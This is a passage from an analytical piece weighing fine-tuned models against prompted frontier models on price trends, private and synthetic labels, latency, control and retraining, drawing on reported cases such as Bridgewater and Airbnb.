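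The true limit is probably higher for most tasks. The 13-fold figure comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and Roodman and Bye caution against treating it as exact. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on games. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, by 75-fold a year at first but 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at 5- to 10-fold. At the low end of that range ($k = 5$), the limit is about seven and a half months of today's spending. The bank also gets the lower price only by switching to a newer model, and has to retest its prompt each time.

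### What could keep a tuned model ahead?

Private labels are the best answer to the objection when no prompted model can match the one trained on them. None of the frontier models Bridgewater tested reached its trained model's 84.7% accuracy, so a cut in their prices would have been of limited use. GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 but was only slightly more accurate on these tasks. *Small but mighty* (2026), a comment by the law firm CMS on a Financial Times article, suggests that models for whole professions are often soon overtaken, but that training on one firm's own data may give a more lasting advantage. Bridgewater (2026) later reported that training on expert-corrected labels also helped a very large open model beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 at writing database queries.

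This reply does not work for synthetic labels from a frontier model, because anyone can prompt that model directly. In a Google Cloud customer story, models trained on labels from Gemini were a couple of percentage points less accurate than the Gemini models that produced the labels. Training on synthetic labels can save time and money, but any accuracy advantage will be small at best unless people correct the labels or a program checks them. Private labels can also go into a frontier model's prompt, so a fair test has to include a frontier model prompted with as many of them as will fit.

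Response time matters to fewer users but is harder for the large models to match. None of the proprietary models that generate text met Airbnb's limit of 200 milliseconds. TypeSafe already sells a faster alternative, Jev, which returns a probability instead of text. In Airbnb's test, Jev was the most accurate untuned model that responded in under 100 milliseconds, but it was less accurate than the fine-tuned model and cost nearly five times as much as the GPU at Airbnb's volume.

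Rosenblat emphasises control. A company that runs its own model can restrict it to valid outputs, such as legal chess moves, read the probability of every token and decide what to cache. Airbnb used token probabilities to choose how many false alarms to accept. Much of this is an argument for open weights rather than for fine-tuning, since an untuned open-weight model offers the same access.

The owner of a tuned model can also benefit from progress by training a newer base model on the same examples. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by about four months on average. Most of those open-weight models have far more than 14 billion parameters, so the lag for small models may be longer. Retraining may cost little more than the original training run, because the labels already exist, but the results for Gemma 4 26B show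 that examples that work well on one base model can do little for another. The bank would need to keep a labelled test set and compare the retrained model, the old one and the current prompted models on it before replacing anything.
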